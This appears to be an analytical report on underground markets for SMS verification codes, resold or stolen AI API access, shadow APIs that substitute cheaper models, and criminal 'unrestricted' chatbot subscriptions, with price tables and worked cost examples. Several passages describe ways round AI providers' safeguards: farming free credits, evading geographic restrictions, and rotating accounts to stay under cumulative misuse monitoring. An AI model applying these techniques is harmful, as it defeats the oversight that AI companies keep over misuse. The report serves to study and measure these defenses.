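An SMS verification service rents out a phone number for long enough to receive one sign-up code. The customer picks a platform and a country, pays, and gets a number to type into the platform's sign-up form. The platform texts its code to that number, and the service passes the code on to the customer. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* points out that the customer doesn't need the phone itself, because registering an account takes only one text.

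Some services keep thousands of SIM cards in SIM boxes, also called SIM farms, devices that can hold hundreds of cards each. Others use virtual numbers, which telecom companies sell to businesses in bulk. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, Dek explains that virtual numbers are cheap but often carry data that identifies the provider, so many platforms have learned to block them. A number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card looks much like any other customer's.

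The services compete with free websites that display incoming texts to anyone. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these disposable numbers, found one-time codes in nearly 80% of the messages. It also found that messages used to create fake accounts had grown since 2018 from thousands a year to millions, and that Google, Facebook and some banks were still sending codes to the numbers. An attacker may therefore pay nothing to pass the phone check on some platforms.

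### From seventeen vendors to one price

The Cambridge group found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic in the spring of 2023 and chose five of the ten busiest for the index. A vendor qualified if a program could collect its prices and stock for free, preferably without logging in, and if its verifications were about as good as the others'. The group left out the second-busiest vendor, which required a login and charged more. It kept three others in reserve, two of them partly because it suspected them of reselling other vendors' numbers. By elimination, the five it chose include another suspected reseller and a vendor suspected of using virtual numbers.

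The paper relied on four vendors, which Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) names as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. According to the University of Cambridge, the index also uses four vendors at any one time, so its vendors can change while the paper's data stay fixed. SMSPVA told Reuters that it was a legal company whose customers included software testers, marketers and people protecting their privacy.

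For each platform in each country, the index averages the vendors' prices and gives more weight to vendors with more stock:

index price = sum of (price × stock) / total stock

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vendor has 9,000 codes at 10 cents and another has 1,000 at 30 cents. The index price is 12 cents. But some codes work more often than others. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and more than 90% of the time with another, largely because the first used virtual numbers and the second used physical SIM cards. If the 10-cent vendor had the 21% success rate, the other had the 90% rate, and neither gave refunds, a verified account would cost about 48 cents with the cheaper codes and 33 cents with the more expensive ones, both far above the index price. Some platforms also ban the attacker's network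 address after a failed attempt.

The stock figures also need careful reading, because they count verifications rather than SIM cards. Vendors keep millions of verifications available for countries such as the United States and Britain, but "one SIM card can be used for hundreds of different platforms," Dek told the university. A vendor who lists every card for 500 platforms needs only 2,000 cards to show a million verifications.

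### Prices by country and platform

Press reports mix prices from different days, countries and platforms. The university's own figures are average prices for one verification, across all platforms, for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The university also gives prices by platform. The table below lists them alongside prices for a Malaysian number on December 23, 2025. The Malaysian prices come from Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), as reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025).

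| Platform | All countries, year to July 2025 | Malaysia, December 23, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1.42 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $0.66 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | – |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $0.13 |
| LinkedIn | $0.11 | – |
| X | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | – |
| Facebook | $0.08 | $0.18 |
| Google and YouTube | – | $0.05 |
| Discord | – | $0.01 |

The university's 8-cent figure is for "Meta", presumably Facebook, since Instagram has a separate figure. Reuters found on the index's website that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Both prices are consistent with the 26-cent American average, which covers hundreds of platforms. COTSI's page lists a typical verification at around 50 cents, which is higher than most of these averages, and doesn't show how that figure was calculated.

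The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. But verification codes can be cheap even when phone plans are expensive. At 26 cents a code, an American number on a $30 monthly plan would cover its cost by receiving about 115 codes a month, and a vendor selling codes for hundreds of platforms could reach that.

These are all asking prices, and the index does not record sales. The Japanese average may therefore include prices that few people pay, since a buyer who doesn't care which country a Facebook account comes from can use a British number for a few cents.

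### How much of the price is the platform's own defense?

Among the prices the university published, a text-message verification costs about 60 times as much in the most expensive country as in the cheapest, and about 13 times as much on the most expensive platform as on the cheapest. The platforms run much the same service everywhere, so their defenses probably don't explain most of the difference between countries.

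Comparing platforms within one country controls for the cost of the SIM card, because the same card can receive codes for both WhatsApp and X. In Malaysia, a WhatsApp code cost 28 times as much as an X code. Roozenbeek told Reuters that codes for messaging apps might cost more because the apps check new accounts more strictly, and he called X "quite lax". In *I Tested 8 SMS Verification Services After SMS-Activate Shut Down*, a post on a competing service's website, Serhat Doğan calls WhatsApp the hardest platform to get past because it detects internet numbers aggressively.

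If failed attempts alone explained the price gap, WhatsApp would have to reject about 96% of the numbers that X accepts. More plausibly, WhatsApp forces vendors to use physical SIM cards, and buyers also want its codes more. A WhatsApp or Telegram account displays its phone number, so someone who wants to pass for a Malaysian needs a Malaysian number. Other users cannot see the number on Facebook or X, so an Indonesian one will do.

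A strict check doesn't seem to be enough to make a code expensive. Doğan describes Google's check as very strict, yet a Malaysian code for Google cost 5 cents, the same as one for X. A code for the delivery app Lalamove cost 80 cents, more than one for Telegram, though Lalamove is unlikely to have a better defense than Google. Lalamove accounts are probably worth more to buyers, or useful only with a local number.

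The platforms' prices also depend on one another. Dek says that vendors recover the cost of a SIM card by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the many smaller platforms. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a card costs $1 and a vendor breaks even by selling one WhatsApp code for 60 cents and eight codes for other platforms at 5 cents each. If WhatsApp starts rejecting the card, the vendor has to charge 12.5 cents for each of the other eight to break even, so a defense at WhatsApp raises the other platforms' prices. But once a vendor has paid for the card, an extra code costs almost nothing, so Discord's 1-cent price may reflect spare capacity more than a weak check.

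An attacker who wants many accounts can avoid buying codes from vendors by buying SIM cards and reusing them, as the sellers of Google accounts did. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a modeling paper, takes its prices from the 2014 study of those accounts, with codes at 14 cents each. At those prices, a 14-cent SIM card is cheaper than buying codes if it is used for at least two accounts, and a 42-cent card if it is used for at least four. With five accounts on each card, the price of a code is 1.7 to 5 times the phone cost per account, ignoring the cost of the device that holds the cards.

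One purpose of COTSI is to show which platforms are best at combating manipulation. The price of a sign-up code isn't enough to show this, because it doesn't reflect anything a platform does after sign-up. WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals", and Reuters notes that a verified account may still get blocked.

NATO StratCom COE's *Black market social media manipulation* mapped the long-standing trade in clicks, likes and shares, and a later survey cited by COTSI found that €10 would buy 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At a tenth of a euro cent per like, an account that costs 10 US cents to verify has to deliver almost 90 likes to pay for its text message. If a platform shut such accounts off after 20 likes, the text message's cost per like would be more than four times the sale price, but the index would still be 10 cents.

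### Sixty-one elections

Dek and colleagues also used the data to look for influence campaigns. They examined prices and stock for eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The platforms were Google (including YouTube and Gmail), Facebook, Instagram, X, WhatsApp, TikTok, LinkedIn and Telegram. Before an election, prices in the country holding it rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

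The researchers think demand increases in the country that is voting because a campaign on WhatsApp or Telegram needs local numbers, which voters can see. Roozenbeek told the university that on Facebook, an account from Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing where it comes from.

The university's account gives these averages without margins of error, so it isn't clear whether most elections raised prices by about 15% or a few raised them by much more. Testing eight platforms also makes a false positive more likely. If elections had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least two of eight independent tests would give one about 6% of the time. False positives would seldom fall on exactly the two apps that display phone numbers, though, so the pattern is stronger evidence than the 6% suggests, particularly if the researchers predicted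 it beforehand.

Higher demand is the most likely cause of the price increases before elections. Tighter checks by the platforms could also have raised prices, but Meta owns WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, and of the three, only WhatsApp's codes became more expensive. Stricter rules on buying SIM cards before a vote would have raised Facebook's price as well. The prices don't show who was buying. Dek suspects that state-backed groups mostly use their own equipment and outsource only some of the work to this market.

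Stock falls both when customers buy more and when a vendor loses SIM cards, so stock figures alone cannot distinguish the two. Sales records would, because sales rise in the first case and fall in the second.

Some of the rise could come from the averaging. Suppose one vendor has 1,000 Telegram codes at 80 cents and another has 500 at $1.10, for an index price of 90 cents. If customers buy 750 of the cheaper codes, the index price rises 11%, to $1.00, though neither vendor has changed his price. A later buyer still pays more if he needs more than the 250 cheap codes that remain.

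If vendors could get local numbers immediately at a constant cost, extra demand would not raise the price. The increase suggests that a month is too short for them to stock up, or that a few large vendors can charge more when customers are in a hurry. Either way, demand can raise the price while the defense stays the same. A platform that judged its phone check by the index might conclude that the check had improved by 15% whenever a country held an election. The 2013–2014 fall in Google account prices was two to three times as large, so an alarm set at 30% would not be triggered by an average election.

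The extra cost is small for the buyers. At the average WhatsApp price, a thousand accounts would cost $1,173 instead of $1,020.

### A law, a raid and a closure

Several events since the paper's data ended in July 2025 could be used to test what moves the price. In September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers rather than raising their price. These had been the cheapest in the university's list, at 8 cents. Vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

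About a month later, Russian phone companies began blocking Telegram's and WhatsApp's sign-up texts on the authorities' instructions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) cites a test by the Russian site Durov Code in which two of three SIM cards still received Telegram's text. The block would make Russian Telegram accounts harder to create, so sellers could charge more for them even though neither Telegram nor WhatsApp had improved its defenses.

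On October 10, 2025, police from several countries raided a network of SIM boxes in an operation called SIMCARTEL. They seized 1,200 devices, 40,000 active SIM cards and two websites, gogetsms.com and apisim.com, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. Criminals had used the network to create almost 50 million fake accounts, or almost 1,250 for every card seized, though the network had presumably used many more cards than the police found. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and more than 3,000 fraud victims.

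No one seems to have published what happened to prices after the raid, although COTSI would have kept collecting them. Neither seized website is among the four vendors that Reuters named, so those vendors' prices would have moved only if the network had been supplying them or if its customers turned to them. Any change would be harder to interpret because Lithuanian police had raided a separate network in Vilnius early in the same month and the Russian ban was only weeks old. Since the SIMCARTEL network offered numbers from more than 80 countries, a fair test would compare prices in those countries with prices in countries it didn't cover.

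SMS-Activate, one of the paper's four vendors, then shut down. Davis, in *SMS Activate Alternatives*, dates the closure to December 29, 2025, and Doğan dates it to December 22. Both posts recommend replacements, and neither is strong evidence about the date. There is no published analysis of how the closure affected prices. It could have moved the index even if no vendor changed a price. For example, if SMS-Activate had held half the stock at 10 cents and the others held the rest at 14 cents, removing it would raise the average from 12 cents to 14, or 17%, which is more than the average election effect.

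The cleanest test may come when Britain's ban on SIM farms takes effect. The University of Cambridge says Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, but the offense was still in a bill that December, when the government published the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025). The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government had said the ban would start six months later, or around October 29, 2026. In July 2026 it issued guidance for police and the public, the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026).

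Anyone who possesses or supplies a SIM farm without a good reason, or without making adequate checks, will face an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The law mainly targets fraudsters who send thousands of scam texts. An earlier Home Office consultation, *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*, found that popular online marketplaces sold the devices cheaply and asked buyers for little or no proof of identity.

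The 10-cent price of a British verification may barely change after the ban, because a British SIM card can receive texts in a SIM box abroad. The suspects in the Lithuanian case had traveled around Europe buying cards in bulk, according to the Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. An unchanged price would not mean that farms in Britain had survived the ban. If the price rises, comparing it with prices in similar countries would show whether the ban or a wider change was responsible.

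### Should governments make SIM cards harder to buy?

The Cambridge researchers propose ID checks for SIM card buyers, arguing that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation by making fake accounts more expensive (Min, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*). They also want platforms to label accounts with their country of origin, as X recently began to do. Their best evidence for SIM rules is the price gap between Japan and countries like Britain.

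Japan's rules raise the price of Japanese numbers only. Someone who wants to mislead Japanese users on Facebook can register with a British number at a fiftieth of the cost. The rules protect WhatsApp and Telegram users better, because a foreign number is visible there. Country labels on accounts could extend this protection to other platforms by giving manipulators a reason to pay for Japanese accounts. The researchers concede that people can get around the labels, and many of the vendors they studied sell ways to do it.

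Stricter rules would also affect people who don't run bots. In teleforce's Hacker News thread *Price of a bot army revealed across online platforms*, a reader with no mobile phone contract wrote that most sites reject his internet number, so he often has to use these "shady" services to open his own accounts. Governments can also misuse the rules. According to heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp*, Russia was blocking sign-up texts to control information while also limiting how many SIM cards a person could own.

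Higher verification prices would affect sellers of cheap engagement most. At the Japanese average of $4.93, a seller would have to deliver more than 4,000 likes from each account to recover the cost of verifying it. A government-backed campaign with a few hundred accounts would pay only one or two thousand dollars in total.

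## Resold and stolen access to AI models

The Cambridge index records the price of a text code for opening a new AI account, but many buyers would rather pay someone else for access to a model. AI companies sell this access to software developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Underground sellers offer the same access for less, or in countries where the AI company doesn't sell it.

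### Where sellers get it

Some sellers use free credit to resell access to AI models. In August 2026 Okta, a company that sells login systems and protection against fake sign-ups, described a service called Poison Claude, which resells Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon gives new customers of its cloud business $100 in credit, which they can spend on Claude, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Poison Claude collects accounts with such credit, sends each customer's request through one of them, and charges 5–15% of the official token price. Another service, Ecomagent, claims to use the credit that companies offer to startups, which can reach $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google.

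Both services left a status page open by mistake. Poison Claude's showed 881 users, 872 of them active, and Ecomagent's showed fewer than 1,000 users. Few subscription businesses have 99% of their customers active, so "active" may only mean that the service had not closed the account.

Collecting credit takes many sign-ups. Okta also describes an AI video company whose free trial received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses, over 400 per address. The August post dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a September summary of the same research, puts them within a single month of this year, so "2023" is probably a misprint.

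Other sellers steal access. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy data from a victim's browser, take API keys, which let software use an account, and session tokens, which keep a browser logged in and are unrelated to the tokens that AI companies bill for. A thief with a session token needs no password or text code. Kirk describes data from 5,871 infected computers released on Telegram in August 2026. It held thousands of unexpired session tokens for AI and other technology companies, but only dozens of valid API keys, roughly one for every hundred computers. The owner of a stolen key pays for whatever the buyers do with it. One software architect got a $25,000 bill in April, and an organization's bill reached nearly $1 million.

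Access can also cost nothing. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn the free version of an AI product, such as the ChatGPT website, into an API. Programmers created 93% of them in 2026. Most imitate the messages that the product's own website or app sends. In about a fifth of the 1,588 connections the researchers traced, the software can choose among several accounts to use the free allowance of each. One project uses a restaurant chain's customer-support chatbot to write code. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 prohibit at least one of these practices.

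Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to a commercial model without disclosing how they get it. Many serve countries where the AI company does not. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it asks new customers for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the services that Chinese developers use instead, which they call transfer stations. Customers pay through WeChat or Alipay and point their software at the reseller's server, which forwards their requests through accounts abroad. According to Qian, resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit, buy other people's unused quota, exploit corporate and educational discounts, and divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts come from people who paid with stolen cards.

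### From 95% off to seven times the official price

Okta puts the usual discount at 70–90% of the subscription price. eSentire, another security company, collected advertisements from underground markets in late 2025. The table compares the advertised prices with the official ones, counting a year of ChatGPT Plus as twelve monthly payments.

| Offer | Asking price | Official price | Discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
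| ChatGPT Plus, shared account, one month | $6.99 | $20 | 65% |
| ChatGPT Plus, shared account, one year | $34.99 | $240 | 85% |
| ChatGPT Plus, upgrade of the buyer's account, one month | $15 | $20 | 25% |
| ChatGPT Pro, shared account, one month | $24.99 | $200 | 88% |
| ChatGPT Pro, account set up by the seller, one month | $80 | $200 | 60% |
| ChatGPT Pro, upgrade of the buyer's account, one month | $120 | $200 | 40% |
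| Google AI Pro, 15 months | $35 | $404.85 | 91% |
| Perplexity Pro, one year | $9.99 | $200 | 95% |

The discount from OpenAI's $200 price shrinks as the buyer gets more control. The same seller charged $80 for a Pro account he could still log into and $120 to upgrade the buyer's own account. A second seller also charged $120. eSentire thinks such sellers probably pay OpenAI with stolen cards, which cost $5–20 each. If so, $120 is at least six times the price of a card, and the sellers seem to be basing their prices on OpenAI's rather than on their own costs.

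The seller of the shared Plus accounts promised a free replacement if anything went wrong in the first month. A year costs the same as five separate months, so it makes sense only for buyers who expect the account to last more than five months. Alexander Feick of eSentire says that criminals who use AI accounts for phishing expect to lose them every few weeks. They would do better to buy by the month and have the seller replace lost accounts for free.

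Stolen logins are even cheaper. eSentire found four "stealer logs", each holding everything an infostealer took from one computer, that included a ChatGPT or OpenAI login. Each cost $10, about the lowest price for any log, so the AI login seems to have added nothing to the price. Another criminal gave away logins for 25 OpenAI accounts. These prices seem too low if a stolen account can run up a $25,000 bill, just as pennies seemed too low for bank logins with the advertised balances. Presumably most stolen AI accounts have low spending limits or owners who soon notice.

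Okta and eSentire sell protection against the fraud they describe, and each chose which advertisements to report. People with nothing to sell report similar prices, at least for China. Qian, who relied on informal conversations and desk research, gives the usual rate as one yuan (about 14 cents) for $1 of official usage, a discount of about 86%. A Chinese user's post on the forum LessWrong, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, reports dozens of services on the shopping site Taobao charging a tenth to a fifth of official prices. These are not three separate measurements, because Okta's post cites ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Qian's article. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also warns that Qian's article rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

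The most carefully recorded prices are much higher. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded what three popular shadow APIs charged for eight models on December 6, 2025. Of the 24 offers, 12 were cheaper than the official price, three were the same and nine were more expensive. Most of the discounts were between 20% and 40%. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI and Google for all six of their models, and another charged seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Customers who could buy from Google directly would have had no reason to pay that, but most of the researchers who used shadow APIs worked in places such as China, where they couldn't.

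### What a discount measures

A seller who runs on free credit has to replace accounts as he uses them up, so his costs set a floor under the price:

cost per dollar of usage = cost of an account / credit spent before shut-off

A dollar of usage here means usage the AI company would have charged $1 for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller spends $5 to obtain an account with $100 in credit, so each dollar of usage costs him 5 cents. If Amazon gets better at spotting such accounts and closes them after they have spent $50, his cost rises to 10 cents. It also rises to 10 cents if Amazon halves the credit offer to save money. The resale price would double in both cases, so someone who watched only that price could not tell whether Amazon had improved its defenses or cut its promotion.

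The resale price per token also depends on the provider's list price. If Anthropic halves its price per token, $100 of credit buys twice as many tokens, so the resale price per token can fall by half even if accounts are no easier to get.

Poison Claude's prices still give some information about Amazon's sign-up checks. At 5–15% of the official price, $100 in credit sells for $5–15. Unless the service has other income, an account must cost it less than that, or less than $10–30 if it also collects the second $100. The limit is much lower for Anthropic's $5 credit, which sells for 70 cents at 14 cents on the dollar. An American sign-up code costs 26 cents on average, which leaves 44 cents for a payment card, a network address and labor. Larger credits and divided subscriptions are therefore probably more important sources of resold access.

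Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. No one has verified how common this is. If it is common, resellers could charge less for access than it costs them and cover the loss by selling data.

None of these quantities depends on how well a model refuses harmful requests. Most buyers seem to want ordinary use of AI models, either at a low price or because the models are blocked where they live. For *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, WIRED interviewed academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Even on the criminal markets that eSentire watched, one seller suggested ChatGPT Plus as a virtual friend for lonely people. If Anthropic made Claude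 twice as hard to misuse, programmers would not notice and would pay the same price.

Misuse that gets accounts banned can raise the resale price, but only slightly if the service spreads the loss over many customers. Suppose one of Poison Claude's 872 active users sends harmful requests that get a $10 account banned every day. If all the users shared the loss equally, each would pay about 1 cent more a day, including the one who caused the bans. The resale price would therefore reflect almost none of the cost of that user's misuse.

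### Paying for one model and getting another

A reseller can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than the customer ordered. This is the same lemon problem as in the card channels. A buyer could test for it by comparing the answers with those of the official API, but many customers use a shadow API because they can't reach the official one.

Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences for the addresses of unofficial services, or shadow APIs, then looked on GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They then sent a fixed set of questions to 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three services they call A, E and H, and compared the answers with those of known models.

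Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised: five at service A, two at E and four at H. On servers that the researchers set up themselves, the method missed 5% of dishonest endpoints and wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches. The other 14 services may be better or worse.

Here are some of the results.

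| Service | Model sold | Price against the official one | Model that the answers matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | GPT-5 | Same | GLM-4-9B |
| E | GPT-5 | 29% lower | GLM-4-9B |
| H | GPT-5 | 9% higher | GPT-5 |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | 9% higher | Qwen2.5-7B |
| H | GPT-5-mini | 9% higher | GPT-5 |
| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | About 7 times as high | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| E | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27–29% lower | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

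GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are small models that anyone can download and run. H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini but probably supplied Qwen, so a price index that included H's price would have recorded the price of Qwen as the price of GPT-4o-mini.

Oddly, in four of the eleven failures, including three in the table, the answers matched a model that officially costs more than the one sold. Service E charged 29 cents per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged $2.50. A reseller paying Google's prices would lose money at that rate, so either E got its access almost free or the test misidentified the model because the two are closely related.

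The match with GLM-4-9B is doubtful too. On a mathematics competition, "GPT-5" from A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. A second statistical test found that A's and E's answers differed from those of GPT-5, so customers were probably getting a different model, perhaps one stronger than GLM-4-9B that the researchers had no sample of.

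Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through each, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited how long the model could reason before answering, which would save money without changing the model.

The substitution also affects criminals. When the researchers used a known jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official model's answers scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness and the shadow APIs' answers scored about 0.67, so a criminal who bought the cheaper access would have got less dangerous help.

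Resellers can also charge for more tokens than the customer used. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For identical requests, five reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six resellers, and all six charged for exactly the usage they reported. One of those six had reported extra tokens and charged for them. Some of the extra tokens may be instructions that the reseller adds to every request.

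Substitution and padding can turn a large discount into a surcharge. Take Qian's rate of 14 cents per dollar of usage, and suppose that a reseller sends half of all requests to a model that is worthless to the customer. A dollar's worth of real answers then costs 28 cents. If the reseller also adds 4,200 tokens to each request and bills them at the full rate, the cost of the input depends on its length:

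| Length of request | Tokens billed | Cost per dollar of official input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens | 5,200 | $1.46 |
| 100,000 tokens | 104,200 | $0.29 |

Someone with short questions would pay more than the official price, while a programmer who sends long files would still save about 70%. Qian points out that the programmer also faces a further cost, because AI companies charge very little for text they recently processed for the same account, and resellers lose this saving when they move a customer to another account.

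The 50% in this example is invented, and the true share is hard to measure. Wu and colleagues tested for substitution with questions that the advertised model could answer and cheaper models mostly couldn't. They tried the test on mixtures of answers from GPT-6 Astra and its cheaper relative, GPT-6 Luna. It flagged the mixture 78% of the time when half the answers came from Luna, but only 4% of the time when a quarter did, so a seller who substitutes sparingly would usually go undetected.

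Resellers that charge more may be more honest, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten low-price resellers for at least one model, but only two of ten that charged the official price or more. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and the sample was not random. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy and concluded that price "cannot serve as even a weak proxy" for quality. But their 24 endpoints belong to only three sellers, too few to rule out a relationship.

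Prepaying is also risky, because four of the 17 shadow APIs in the audit had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. A customer who deposits $15 and loses half of it when the service closes has paid twice the listed price for the usage they received.

### How long accounts last

How long accounts last is the least documented part of this market. Feick's "every few weeks" is an expert's impression of accounts used for crime. WIRED reports that Chinese users often say Anthropic suspended them without warning, but no one has measured how long their accounts had lasted. Anthropic told WIRED that it uses several detection systems, including identity checks, and works to disrupt the resellers' networks.

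AI companies know how long each account stays open, but the available figures count only accounts and messages. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports Anthropic's count as more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. At a hypothetical price of $10 per account, each exchange would have cost about 1.5 cents. The average may combine a few accounts that sent most of the messages with many that Anthropic caught immediately. These customers also wanted ordinary answers in bulk, so the average does not show how long an account would last if its owner asked for help with a weapon.

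A ban may not affect the reseller's customer. Qian writes that resellers rotate accounts before Anthropic flags them and can replace a banned account within hours. The customer keeps the same login with the reseller and may not notice the change.

### Designing an index of AI account prices

A useful index would follow the same kinds of account over time, because each has to get past a different check.

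| Account | What the seller must get past | Known price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | A text code and often a payment card | The code only, in the Cambridge index |
| Aged | The same checks, then months without a ban | None for AI accounts |
| Identity-verified | A government ID and a live selfie | None |
| Approved for restricted capabilities | The AI company's review of the applicant | None |

Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a selfie in April 2026. The closest thing to a price for passing such a check comes from Worldcoin, which identifies people by their irises. Qian reports that scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. An AI account might cost more or less. A seller who has recruited someone to pass an identity check can spread the cost by using the same face at several AI companies or at a bank.

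As with chip and chipless cards, the price difference between two types of account from one seller on one day would be more informative than either price alone. The index should also record that day's official token price and credit offers, so readers can see whether a promotion affected account prices.

Checking whether advertised accounts work would require buying and using them. Okta contacted a seller who wanted $40 for an account with an AI video company and claimed that it would last longer than a hacked one because he had created it himself. The offer was a scam, and the criminal forum BreachForums had banned him, but a price index built from advertisements would have included his $40.

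For each purchase, the index would report:

cost per completed query = price paid / queries that the advertised model answered before shut-off

The cost per query would need to be measured separately for ordinary questions and for requests that the AI company's monitoring ought to catch. The cost of ordinary questions would reflect the price of computing, and the extra cost of the other requests would reflect the monitoring. If an account costs $10 and answers 1,000 ordinary questions, but lasts only 50 queries when someone misuses it, the costs are 1 cent and 20 cents per query. The table shows how two later changes would affect these costs.

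| | Ordinary query | Misuse query | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 1 cent | 20 cents | 20 |
| The account's price doubles | 2 cents | 40 cents | 20 |
| The company bans misusers after 25 queries | 1 cent | 40 cents | 40 |

The cost of misuse doubles in both cases, but the ratio changes only when the monitoring improves. An attacker who knows about the limit can avoid some of the cost. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied monitoring that adds up a user's suspicious requests over time, which depends on the user keeping the same account. The paper notes that attackers may rotate accounts. Someone who moved to a new $10 account after every 40 queries would pay 25 cents per query and never reach the ban at 50. Testers should therefore try several rotation schedules and report the cheapest.

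The index would be hard to run without the AI companies' consent. The researchers who bought fake Twitter accounts had Twitter's consent. Testers would break the terms of service and, in the misuse tests, deliberately set off alarms. They would also have to leave out stolen accounts, since each query would add to a victim's bill. Wu and colleagues bought only from resellers with English websites that took credit cards or PayPal and asked for a deposit of $15 or less. Those rules would have excluded Poison Claude, which takes cryptocurrency, and most of the services that Qian describes.

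The price of accounts approved for restricted capabilities would come closest to measuring a safeguard against misuse, because a programmer looking for cheap tokens has no reason to pay extra for one. But some buyers would be security researchers whose applications had failed, and so few of these accounts would be on sale that a single scammer could set the price.

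## Jailbreaks for sale: criminal services, bounties and exploit prices

Most customers of AI resellers want ordinary answers at a discount. Someone who wants ransomware or a phishing kit also has to get past the model's refusals, and criminal sellers advertise help with that. They usually sell subscriptions to "unrestricted" chatbots rather than the jailbreak itself, and the customer sees only the answers. The listed price therefore covers the model, the website and the seller's profit as well as the jailbreak, if there is one.

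### Subscriptions to unrestricted chatbots

Security companies have recorded what several of these services charge. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tracked WormGPT 4 and its free rival KawaiiGPT. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes MessiahGPT and APEX AI, both advertised on criminal forums. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* gives the price of Xanthorox, an expensive service, and ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* analyzes a service called Kriminal.

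| Service | Asking price | Underlying model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | Seller claims it is custom-built |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Seller claims it is custom-built |
| Kriminal | $12.99–99 a month | Mainly Grok, rented from xAI |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Seller won't say |
| APEX AI | $100 a month | Unknown |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Seller claims it is custom-built |

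Nobody outside these services has confirmed their claims of custom-built models. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats listed prices as indicative only, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. The names are unreliable too, as Rapid7 says the services now called WormGPT share no code with the original, which closed in August 2023.

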